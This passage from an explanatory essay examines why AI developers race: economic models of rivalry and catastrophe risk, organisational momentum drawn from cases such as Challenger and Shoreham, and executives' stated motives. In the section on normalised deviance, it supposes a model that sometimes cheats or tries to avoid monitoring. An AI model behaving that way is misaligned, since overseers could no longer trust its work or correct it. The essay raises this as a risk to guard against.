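- His chance of winning, which was 1/N, rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Each point is worth π/100 to him.
- The chance that everyone survives falls by ε percent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. Survival is worth 1 + π/N to him, because it spares him the loss of 1 and gives him a one in N chance of the prize.

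He holds back if the gain is no larger than the loss, so απ(N − 1)/N² must be no larger than ε(1 + π/N). Dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives Polborn's condition:

((N − 1)/N²) · (π/(1 + π/N)) · α ≤ ε

With π at 0.1 and α at 1, the left side is about 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five. If the chance of catastrophe also rises in proportion to x, the safest equilibrium has a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 1.5 percent with five. If four of the five players had a π of only 0.01, the chance would still be 1.5 percent, because the fifth player sets the level for all of them. If the fifth player's π were also 0.01, the chance would fall to 0.16 percent.

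A decisive contest makes catastrophe far more likely. With two players, π = 0.1 and α = 30, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent even in the safest equilibrium, although neither player would accept a 10 percent chance in exchange for certain victory if catastrophe were avoided.

The condition shows how safe the players could be if they coordinated well, but they may do worse. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, since a player who gains nothing by loosening safety a little may still gain by loosening it a lot.

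For competition to create danger in this model, at least one player must also want to win. If π is zero for everyone, the left side of the condition is zero and no player has a reason to go beyond the safe level. But if players have even a modest desire for money, power or influence, rivalry can turn it into a large danger.

### Two rivals or many

Polborn's result that two rivals are worse than five is surprising, because most shared harms grow with the number of people causing them. The result comes from the fraction (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five. When there are many rivals, a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so the reward for taking risks is smaller. The main harm stays the same, because a catastrophe kills a player however many rivals he has.

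The result holds only if π is at most 1, which means that nobody would accept worse than even odds of catastrophe for the prize. Polborn thinks this is true of almost everyone. If π were 3 and α were 1, the left side would be 0.30 for two players and 0.33 for three, and three players would be worse than two.

Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which more firms mean more risk, so the two results reflect different assumptions rather than rival schools of economists. In the earlier model, a player's recklessness can destroy him whether or not he would have won. In the later one, firms race to reach AGI first, and the danger comes when AGI arrives. Safety spending probably helps a firm mainly if it wins. With ten firms instead of two, each is less likely to win and has less reason to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also hold the industry's total resources fixed, so each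 new firm shifts existing resources from safety to speed.

Another reason more firms could raise the total risk, even if each became more careful, is that each might be able to cause a catastrophe independently. Polborn's players all face the same hidden threshold, so if five companies stop at the same level, that level is either safe for all five or fatal, and the fifth company adds no danger of its own. If each company could cause a catastrophe independently, each would still face the same trade-off. With π at 0.1 and α at 1, each would accept a 2.3 percent risk when there were two companies and 1.5 percent when there were five, but the total chance of catastrophe would rise from 4.6 percent to 7.5 percent.

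Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar pattern in a more detailed model of AI companies. If the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account as more labs join, so each goes faster. In that case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If each lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

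The right assumption for AI depends on what would cause a catastrophe. If every developer uses similar methods and those methods fail at a certain level of capability, the developers share one threshold, as in Polborn's model. If the cause would be a careless decision or a security failure at one company, each company adds a separate risk. Both seem possible, so additional frontier developers probably increase the total danger, but there is little reason to think that an industry of two would be safe.

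### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Private gain and competition are hard to tell apart, since a company that races to win a prize has both motives. Gan tried to separate them with a model of the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

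Three labs racing each other go at full speed. If they could choose one pace together, they would go far more slowly, even if they considered only their own interests and ignored harm to the public. A rule setting that pace for all three would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

The labs go faster than this because each hopes to win the prize ahead of the others, and because each considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan removed these causes one at a time. If speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, the period lasts 55 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 percent. By this measure, rivalry appears to explain about 91 percent of the extra danger. If each lab instead considers all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent, and rivalry appears to explain 39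 percent of the extra danger. The two estimates average 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

These percentages are not measurements of the AI industry. Gan set the strength of the rivalry at whatever level was needed to make the three labs race at full speed, so the calculation attributes to rivalry everything that the other causes can't explain. The labs might also hurry because they think the danger is much smaller than 75 percent, or because their managers are overconfident. The calculation does show that labs would go much more slowly if they understood a danger of this size and wanted only to get their profits sooner. They would need another reason to race, and rivalry is a good candidate.

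### When rivals can respond

In the models described so far, each player chooses once. Real companies watch one another and adjust, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The paper also considers risks that grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm paces itself if it advances no faster than safety research does.

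Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress makes its profits grow by 2, each unit of its rival's progress makes them shrink by 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster per unit of time:

- If both firms race, they advance half a unit faster than if both paced, and this adds (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 to the growth of each firm's profits. If the risk is below 0.5, racing together pays better than pacing together, and lasting cooperation is impossible.
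- A leading firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1 in growth. If the risk is above 1, it gains by slowing down for a while even so, and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.
- If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

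The middle case resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate too. Each firm keeps to a slower pace because it knows that if it cheated, the other would start racing again.

Here a greater danger makes restraint easier because the firms respond to each other, whereas in Tan's model it makes no difference, since the rival deploys AGI whatever the other side does. Fear can therefore slow a race if companies can see when a rival slows down and expect it to match their own restraint.

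Secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. If a firm can develop a model privately before releasing it, it can break the agreement and build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. AI companies do have such delays, as OpenAI's unreleased model of September 2026 showed. Information that would make a one-off race more dangerous in Armstrong's model may therefore be essential to a lasting agreement.

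Economists also disagree about what happens if one company slows down first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Polborn's model, one player's caution achieves nothing unless that player was the one tempted to go further. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, rivals slow down slightly if the prize is more than three times that amount, and speed up if it is less. Gan concludes that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them. A company that says slowing down alone would achieve little may well be right.

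### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Races are most dangerous when one winner takes nearly everything. The AI market hasn't worked that way so far. Several developers sell frontier models, and customers can switch when a better one appears. In Gan's model, which allows for this, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Making the contest half as decisive reduces the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

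But companies act on their expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose unless it automates AI research. A developer that expects this will behave as if the contest were decisive, even if second place turns out to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Players in the models also mostly know how dangerous each choice is and what everyone stands to gain. Real executives have no agreed way to estimate the danger and can't see how much risk their rivals would accept. In Polborn's model, this ignorance could be enough to start a reckless race. A careful company that wrongly expects a rival to take a large risk will match it, because it believes that the danger is already there and that caution would only make it lose the prize. Two careful companies could both make this mistake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, among other works, questions whether the real payoffs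 reward racing at all.

The assumption that speed comes at the expense of safety fits AI fairly well. Training stronger models and doing safety research use the same chips, and a company that releases a model sooner has less time to test it. Under enough pressure, companies would probably weaken safety commitments that slow them down. The trade-off isn't strict, since some safety work makes products more reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect of giving each firm more resources depends on the number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, firms with few competitors may use some of the extra resources to improve safety.

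Rules that require more safety work may reduce risk less than expected. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raised the share they spent on making AI more capable from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 percent. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

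Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no knowledge, a slower pace would lengthen the period of danger, so the racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not impose it. Developers who doubt that safety research is making progress could therefore oppose a slowdown without being greedy or afraid of their rivals.

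### Companies and states

People use "the AI race" for both the competition between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and that between the United States and China. The same mathematics can describe both, but the stakes differ. A company that comes second can still sell its products, merge with a rival or move into another business. A state may fear that coming second would end its independence, so Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing is more plausible for states than for companies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance, a question with no equivalent in competition between companies.

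The race between companies would also have to be stopped differently from the race between the United States and China. A government can pass a law that binds every developer in its territory, so no company has to trust its competitors. No authority can bind both countries, so an agreement between them would depend on each side's ability to check what the other was doing and respond if it cheated.

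*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for a national race as a prisoner's dilemma and objects, among other things, that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if two states are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind isn't very capable, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leading state might therefore be able to slow down somewhat without making its rival reckless, as long as it kept its lead.

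If American developers wanted only to stay ahead of China, they could share their discoveries with one another, and the country might advance faster.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its advances in AI capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead of the others, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But Chinese developers could read the same publications. A government that used this approach to slow the race between its own companies would have to accept a smaller lead over foreign rivals or find a way to share the discoveries only at home.

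## Momentum in organisations and investment

A company that builds stronger models to make money or beat rivals should slow down if those motives weaken. Organisational momentum might keep a company building them after its original reason has disappeared, because it already has the staff, chips and routines. Most research on how this happens predates frontier AI and concerns power companies, a nuclear plant and the space shuttle.

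### Systems that become hard to steer

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of technological momentum in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply that studied whole systems instead of single inventions. His later essay *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) counted investment banks, regulators and university engineering departments as parts of the electrical system, alongside the turbines and high-voltage lines. Each part comes to depend on the others. A bank that has lent money for a power station needs electricity sales to hold up, and a department that trains electrical engineers needs someone to hire them.

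Hughes argued that a system gains momentum only after it has grown, so people can steer it more easily when it is young. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) reports that Hughes thought only something as large as a war could disrupt a mature system, but that other historians have found that social movements and new regulation can do so too. Part of the resistance to change is personal, because people have invested money in factories and are emotionally attached to their careers, as The Society Pages, a sociology site, observes.

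London's electricity supply shows how much early rules can matter. From 1882, Parliament passed laws that tied electricity companies to the boundaries of local governments. Early in the twentieth century, greater London still had 65 electrical utilities and 70 small generating stations, while Chicago had a single system with a few large stations. Hughes attributed the small scale of London's system to these laws rather than to any fault in British engineering. But the small scale also made electricity expensive for Londoners.

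Shared expectations can add to momentum. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on the best microchips would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies planned and invested as if the prediction were true, which helped make it true. MacKenzie also describes how a technology that gets an early lead attracts more research, improves faster and leaves its rivals behind, whether or not it was better to begin with.

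AI's equivalent of Moore's Law is the belief that more computing power will keep producing better models. Chipmakers, electricity companies and lenders now plan around it. Inside an AI company, this momentum would mean that nobody has to argue for the next, larger training run, because suppliers are already building what it needs. A method that might be safer would look worse than the established one partly because few people had worked on it.

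### Why companies rarely change their core

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained organisational inertia as a result of selection. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires stable routines, which are hard to change, and an organisation that tries to change them is more likely to fail. Hannan and Freeman applied this to four core features of an organisation: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy.

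In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll report that later studies generally support the theory, but no longer think the list of four is right. They argue that change is dangerous because it spreads. When one department adopts a new rule, other departments find their work no longer fits it, and their adjustments disrupt others in turn. While everyone reorganises, the organisation misses opportunities and loses resources. In their model, the risk of failure rises with the number and strength of the connections between departments and with the time each takes to adjust.

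Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer decided to halve the pace of capability research. Chip orders, product plans, sales forecasts and recruiters' promises to new staff would all be based on the original date for the next model. The heads of the affected departments could each ask for an exception without opposing the decision in principle, and with enough exceptions the pace would hardly change. Most of the managers judging the requests would have been promoted for making larger training runs work.

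### Throwing good money after bad

In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw studied why people persist with a failing course of action. He asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some students made the first decision themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had made it. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed before allocating a second sum. Students who had chosen the division themselves and learned that it had done badly gave it the most money. Staw thought they were trying to justify their first choice.

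A second motive is the hope of recovering a loss. In a 1981 review, Staw pointed out that people can often win back what they have lost by committing more, and each new commitment adds to the amount they have to win back.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which records attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, lists one study with mixed results and one that did not find the effect.

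Escalation in whole organisations may be stronger, because other people come to depend on the project. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, examined the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The local electricity company first estimated the cost at $75 million. It had spent about $5.5 billion when it gave up in 1989, and the plant never sold any electricity.

This theory doesn't fit AI developers well, at least commercially, because their strategy has been succeeding. It would fit better if their safety work were failing. A company that has promised to make powerful AI safe, and finds that it can't yet do so, might build a stronger model in the hope that the model will solve the problem. This could be sound reasoning, because a stronger model might help with safety research. It would be escalation if the company kept giving the same reason after several models had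 failed to help.

Staw and Ross recommended that organisations let someone other than the original decision-maker judge whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. Anthropic has some separation because a trust chooses most of its board, but the people who run the company day to day are judging their own earlier decisions.

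### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the records and rejected the usual explanation of deliberate wrongdoing, which was that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly overruled engineers who warned them not to launch.

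Vaughan found a slower process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they looked for the cause and made a repair, and the next flight returned safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk after these safe returns. When engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organisation and that people tended to explain away unwelcome test results.

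The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger was lost were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 62 percent chance of completing all 24 safely. At 10 percent per launch, the chance would still have been 8 percent.

An AI company might follow the same path if its testers found that a model sometimes cheated or tried to avoid monitoring. The company adds a safeguard and releases the model, and nothing terrible happens. When the next model does the same thing slightly more often, the company already has a name for the problem and a standard response. It can come to accept a higher risk without anyone deciding to or growing careless. Past success may also be a worse guide in AI than it was at NASA, because the shuttle was much the same machine on each flight, whereas each new model can do things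 that the last one couldn't.

### Contracts, staff and automated research

The clearest sources of momentum in AI are contracts for computing power, such as Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion. In November 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres over eight years. That total was about seventy times the annualised revenue OpenAI expected to reach by the end of 2025, which was just over $20 billion.

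Such contracts can give a company reason to continue a project after its plans have failed. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $10 billion a year for a data centre, whether or not it uses the centre, because it expects the models trained there to bring in $15 billion a year. They bring in only $4 billion a year, and the developer would not have signed if it had known this. But it now does better to continue, because it loses $6 billion a year if it continues and the full $10 billion if it stops.

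Nobody in this example is deceiving themselves. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) models managers who, without making any error, keep putting resources into a project after its benefits no longer cover its costs. An outsider who saw only the mounting losses could easily mistake this behaviour for Staw's self-justification. But the developer in the example should keep using the data centre it has and not order another, while an executive trying to prove that the first order was right might well order a second.

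A developer needs revenue to pay for a contract this large, but it doesn't always need a stronger model to earn it. It could fill its data centres by selling access to its existing models. This would work only until customers left for something better, so the contracts push developers to go faster mainly because those developers have competitors.

Release dates are harder to interpret because they can reflect both momentum and rivalry. A regular cycle can create momentum because safety testers have to fit their work into the time before the next launch, and only delays need to be justified. But OpenAI's timing has also followed its rivals'. In December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. It had been working on the model for months, so the release was partly routine, but rivalry probably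 explains the urgency better than habit does.

Automating AI research could make it harder to stop. When people run every experiment, some of them can object, refuse or resign. If AI systems run most of the experiments, work continues unless somebody steps in, and fewer people are in a position to do so. However, automation may also weaken the momentum that comes from staff. A company with thousands of capability researchers must find them other work if it slows down, whereas an automated researcher does not need another job. At the same time, automation may leave more money tied up in chips.

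### How OpenAI became a commercial company

In ten years, OpenAI changed from a nonprofit laboratory into one of the world's largest technology start-ups. Momentum, money and rivalry probably each mattered at a different time, which makes OpenAI a good case for comparing them.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit that would do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They worried that Google would control advanced AI. Either rivalry or sincere belief can explain this step, but momentum can't, since the organisation didn't yet exist.

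In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. It needed this capital because it had decided to compete at the frontier. A laboratory studying safety on small models could have remained a nonprofit. Rivalry best explains the change in structure. Personal gain may have mattered to staff, who could now receive a share of the profits, but Altman took no equity.

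**Products and customers, 2020 to 2023.** OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020. It released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022 and did not expect it to be so popular. Within months it had paying subscribers, a sales operation and a much larger agreement with Microsoft. Momentum becomes a plausible explanation in this period, as the changes resemble the cascades that Hannan and colleagues describe. They quote Alfred Sloan, who said that the later details of General Motors' 1920 reorganisation "could not be deduced by a process of logic" from the original plan. OpenAI's 2019 structure likewise didn't require it to serve hundreds of millions of people, but once it had investors and a popular product, it was easier to keep moving towards being an ordinary company than to move back.

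When OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The board couldn't make its decision last without them, which looks like structural inertia. But money is a simpler explanation for many of the signatures, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. The board had also accused Altman of a lack of candour and hadn't said that it wanted the company to slow down, so the episode is weaker evidence of a push for speed than people often assume.

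Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, without the old limit on investors' returns, and the nonprofit kept control and a stake of about 26 percent. Investors' money was the direct reason for this change, and momentum left OpenAI little choice, because earlier growth had made it dependent on the next round of funding. Officials with legal authority could still change the company's course, however. OpenAI had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

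OpenAI's history also counts against a simple version of structural inertia, because the company changed its form of authority and its way of earning money within a few years and still grew enormously. Hannan and Freeman predicted only that such changes make failure more likely. OpenAI did come close to collapse in November 2023, but a single case can't show how often companies survive changes like these.

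### Weapons programmes that outlived their reasons

Nuclear weapons provide a better test because some of the original reasons for building them disappeared. The United States began to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, but very few colleagues followed. By then the laboratory was a large organisation. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that physicists had expected the design work to be easy, but it ended up needing several thousand staff. Momentum helps to explain why so few scientists left, although the war with Japan also gave them a new reason to continue.

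Later weapons programmes show a similar mixture. In the 1970s the political scientist James Kurth described how American aircraft and missile factories that were running out of work would receive new government orders, often for something similar to their last product. Military need alone doesn't easily explain why the orders followed the factories' schedules so closely. But Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, found that support for weapons producers didn't explain every decision well. Strategy and the interests of government departments seemed to better explain the programme to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough.

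That same programme also outlived one of its main reasons. American officials had argued that they needed the extra warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A 1972 treaty strictly limited those defences, but the United States kept installing the warheads. Its planners had other uses for them by then, such as attacking more targets. When a programme with money and staff loses its purpose, its defenders can often find a new one. This makes momentum hard to recognise, because they still have a current reason to give for continuing.

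The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but its weapons laboratories survived by taking on the job of keeping existing weapons reliable without tests. This suggests that a slowdown in AI might be easier if developers could keep their staff and customers and only had to stop training stronger models.

If an activity stops for long enough, people may lose some of the ability to resume it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing weapons depends on skills that people learn from one another and can't fully write down. If the designers retired without training successors, a country would partly have to reinvent the bomb. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the argument to whole weapons complexes, treating lasting disarmament as dismantling a large system, including its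 materials, skills and institutions.

AI would be harder to uninvent in this way. Training a frontier model also requires unwritten skills, which would weaken during a long halt. But a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and a model that can write software and do research preserves some of its makers' skill. A pause in AI would therefore have to rely more on controlling chips and less on people losing the skills to use them.

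### Does momentum reduce to incentives?

An economist could object that momentum is only a name for incentives that nobody has listed. A company that stops faces penalties under its contracts, and its managers advance their careers by continuing. Hughes would have agreed in part, since he wrote in 1987 that a system's mass comes especially from people and organisations "committed by various interests" to it. Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* reproduces the passage.

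Much of the momentum in AI companies consists of incentives created by past decisions, which can outlast the conditions that led to them. If a treaty bound every frontier developer to the same slow pace, they would no longer fear losing to a rival, but Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. It might therefore resist a rule it would have welcomed before signing its computing contracts. Anyone proposing such a rule would have to consider how developers could pay their suppliers or renegotiate.

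Vaughan's findings are harder to explain by incentives alone. NASA's engineers and managers had strong reasons to prevent an explosion that would kill the crew and ground the shuttle for more than two years. They launched because they had learned from experience to see the damage as normal. Paying them more to be careful wouldn't have helped much if they thought they already were.

### Companies and industries that did change course

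Large systems do decline, and Sovacool and colleagues give the examples of American electric streetcars and British coal. Organisations also abandon projects, as Shoreham's owners did with a finished nuclear plant. OpenAI's pause in 2026 suggests that a frontier developer can interrupt its work too.

These cases show that momentum can be resisted, but they also fit the claim that organisations seldom stop without outside pressure. Shoreham closed after local and state officials refused to support an evacuation plan, and NASA stopped flying after the country watched a shuttle explode. NASA later returned to its old habits. Foam repeatedly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, and engineers came to treat this as a maintenance problem until foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

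The theory could become impossible to refute, because a company that keeps going can be said to have had strong momentum, and one that stops can be said to have met a stronger shock. A fair test would need a developer whose leaders wanted to slow down, whose rivals had already done so, and which could afford the delay. If it carried on at full speed, neither money nor rivalry would explain it well. No frontier developer has yet been in that position, so the case for momentum in AI rests mainly on the contracts and on what happened in other industries.

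## The developers' own reasons

AI executives explain their work by saying that AI will save lives, that somebody will build it anyway, that a careful company improves its whole industry, and that authoritarian governments must not get it first. They rarely cite money, rivalry or momentum. Stating these reasons also helps a company hire and raise money. OpenAI's founders, for example, presented openness as part of their purpose. In January 2016 co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the others that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, although sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails. A stated reason is easier to believe when a company acts on it in ways that a purely selfish company would not.

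### Lives lost to delay

Dario Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he feels the urgency personally.

Amodei made the detailed case two years earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan. He estimated that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and noted that the same few researchers often make several of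 them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guessed that millions of AIs working as researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, but he doubted they could make them a hundred times faster, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to respond.

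If he is right, delay would lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths, and wanting to hurry would be humane.

The same arithmetic can favour waiting. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. Someone who put that chance at 10 percent, and thought a year of safety work would cut it by a twentieth, or 0.5 points, should wait. If they put it at one in a thousand, they should hurry, since even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the danger is and how far a delay would reduce it.

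Amodei has changed his mind about the value of extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A person who cares about saving lives should respond when extra time becomes more useful for reducing risk, but a company interested only in profit would have less reason to.

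Such a person should also care about whatever else keeps treatments from patients. Amodei has asked drug regulators to prepare for many more new medicines, since approval typically takes seven or eight years. His request is only slight evidence of his motives, because faster approval would also help Anthropic sell AI to drug companies.

### Someone will build it anyway

In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He added that the new project would obviously support all regulation. The email is better evidence of his thinking than a later speech because he had no company to defend yet. However, he was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and feared Google.

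Amodei reasons in much the same way, and thinks market forces make the basic development of AI seem inevitable. The argument works only if the newcomer is more careful than its rivals and doesn't speed them up too much. Suppose AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if a careless company builds it first and a 10 percent risk if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a 30 percent chance of being first lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17 percent. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry and adds four percentage points to both figures, the overall risk rises to 21 percent.

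The industry's history makes this a serious worry. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts how researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Each founder may have sincerely expected to be more careful than the company they feared or had left, but together they increased the number of leading developers from one to four.

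Musk put the argument most bluntly in June 2025. He said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then realised that it was happening with or without him and that he could be a spectator or a participant. "I'd rather be a participant," he said, in remarks that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes. He did not say in those remarks that taking part would make AI safer, and someone who wanted only excitement or a share of the profits could have said the same.

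A developer that builds AI only because others would do it less carefully should be willing to give way to someone more careful. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A selfish company might well make such a promise while AGI seemed far away, but it would not keep it. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", which gave it a reason to go fast in the meantime.

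In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise to step aside and the limit on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since dropped the limit. Its April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI may have decided that the promise was unworkable with several rivals close together. Even so, dropping it weakens the claim that OpenAI competes only to keep AI out of less careful hands.

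### A race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful company would make its competitors more careful too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", by which he means companies pushing each other to be more responsible, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote in November 2026 that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

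This is his own account, and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. A researcher with two job offers can compare the companies' published safety policies, but can't easily tell which company watches its unreleased models more closely.

Amodei admits to a tension in the plan. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads them, so the plan is for it to stay at the frontier, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that cared only about profit would also want to stay at the frontier.

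The motives should lead to different behaviour when rivals copy a safety practice. A company that used safety only to attract customers and staff would prefer to be the only safe one, because it would lose part of its advantage whenever a rival caught up. Such a company would have little reason to ask recruits to tell competitors what attracted them, so the request is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. However, Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the slowdown debate, suggests more cynically that Anthropic wants its safety methods to become the industry standard so that it can profit from setting the rules. In that case, Anthropic would gain when others copy it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would be harder to explain cynically if they were large.

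### Authoritarian governments

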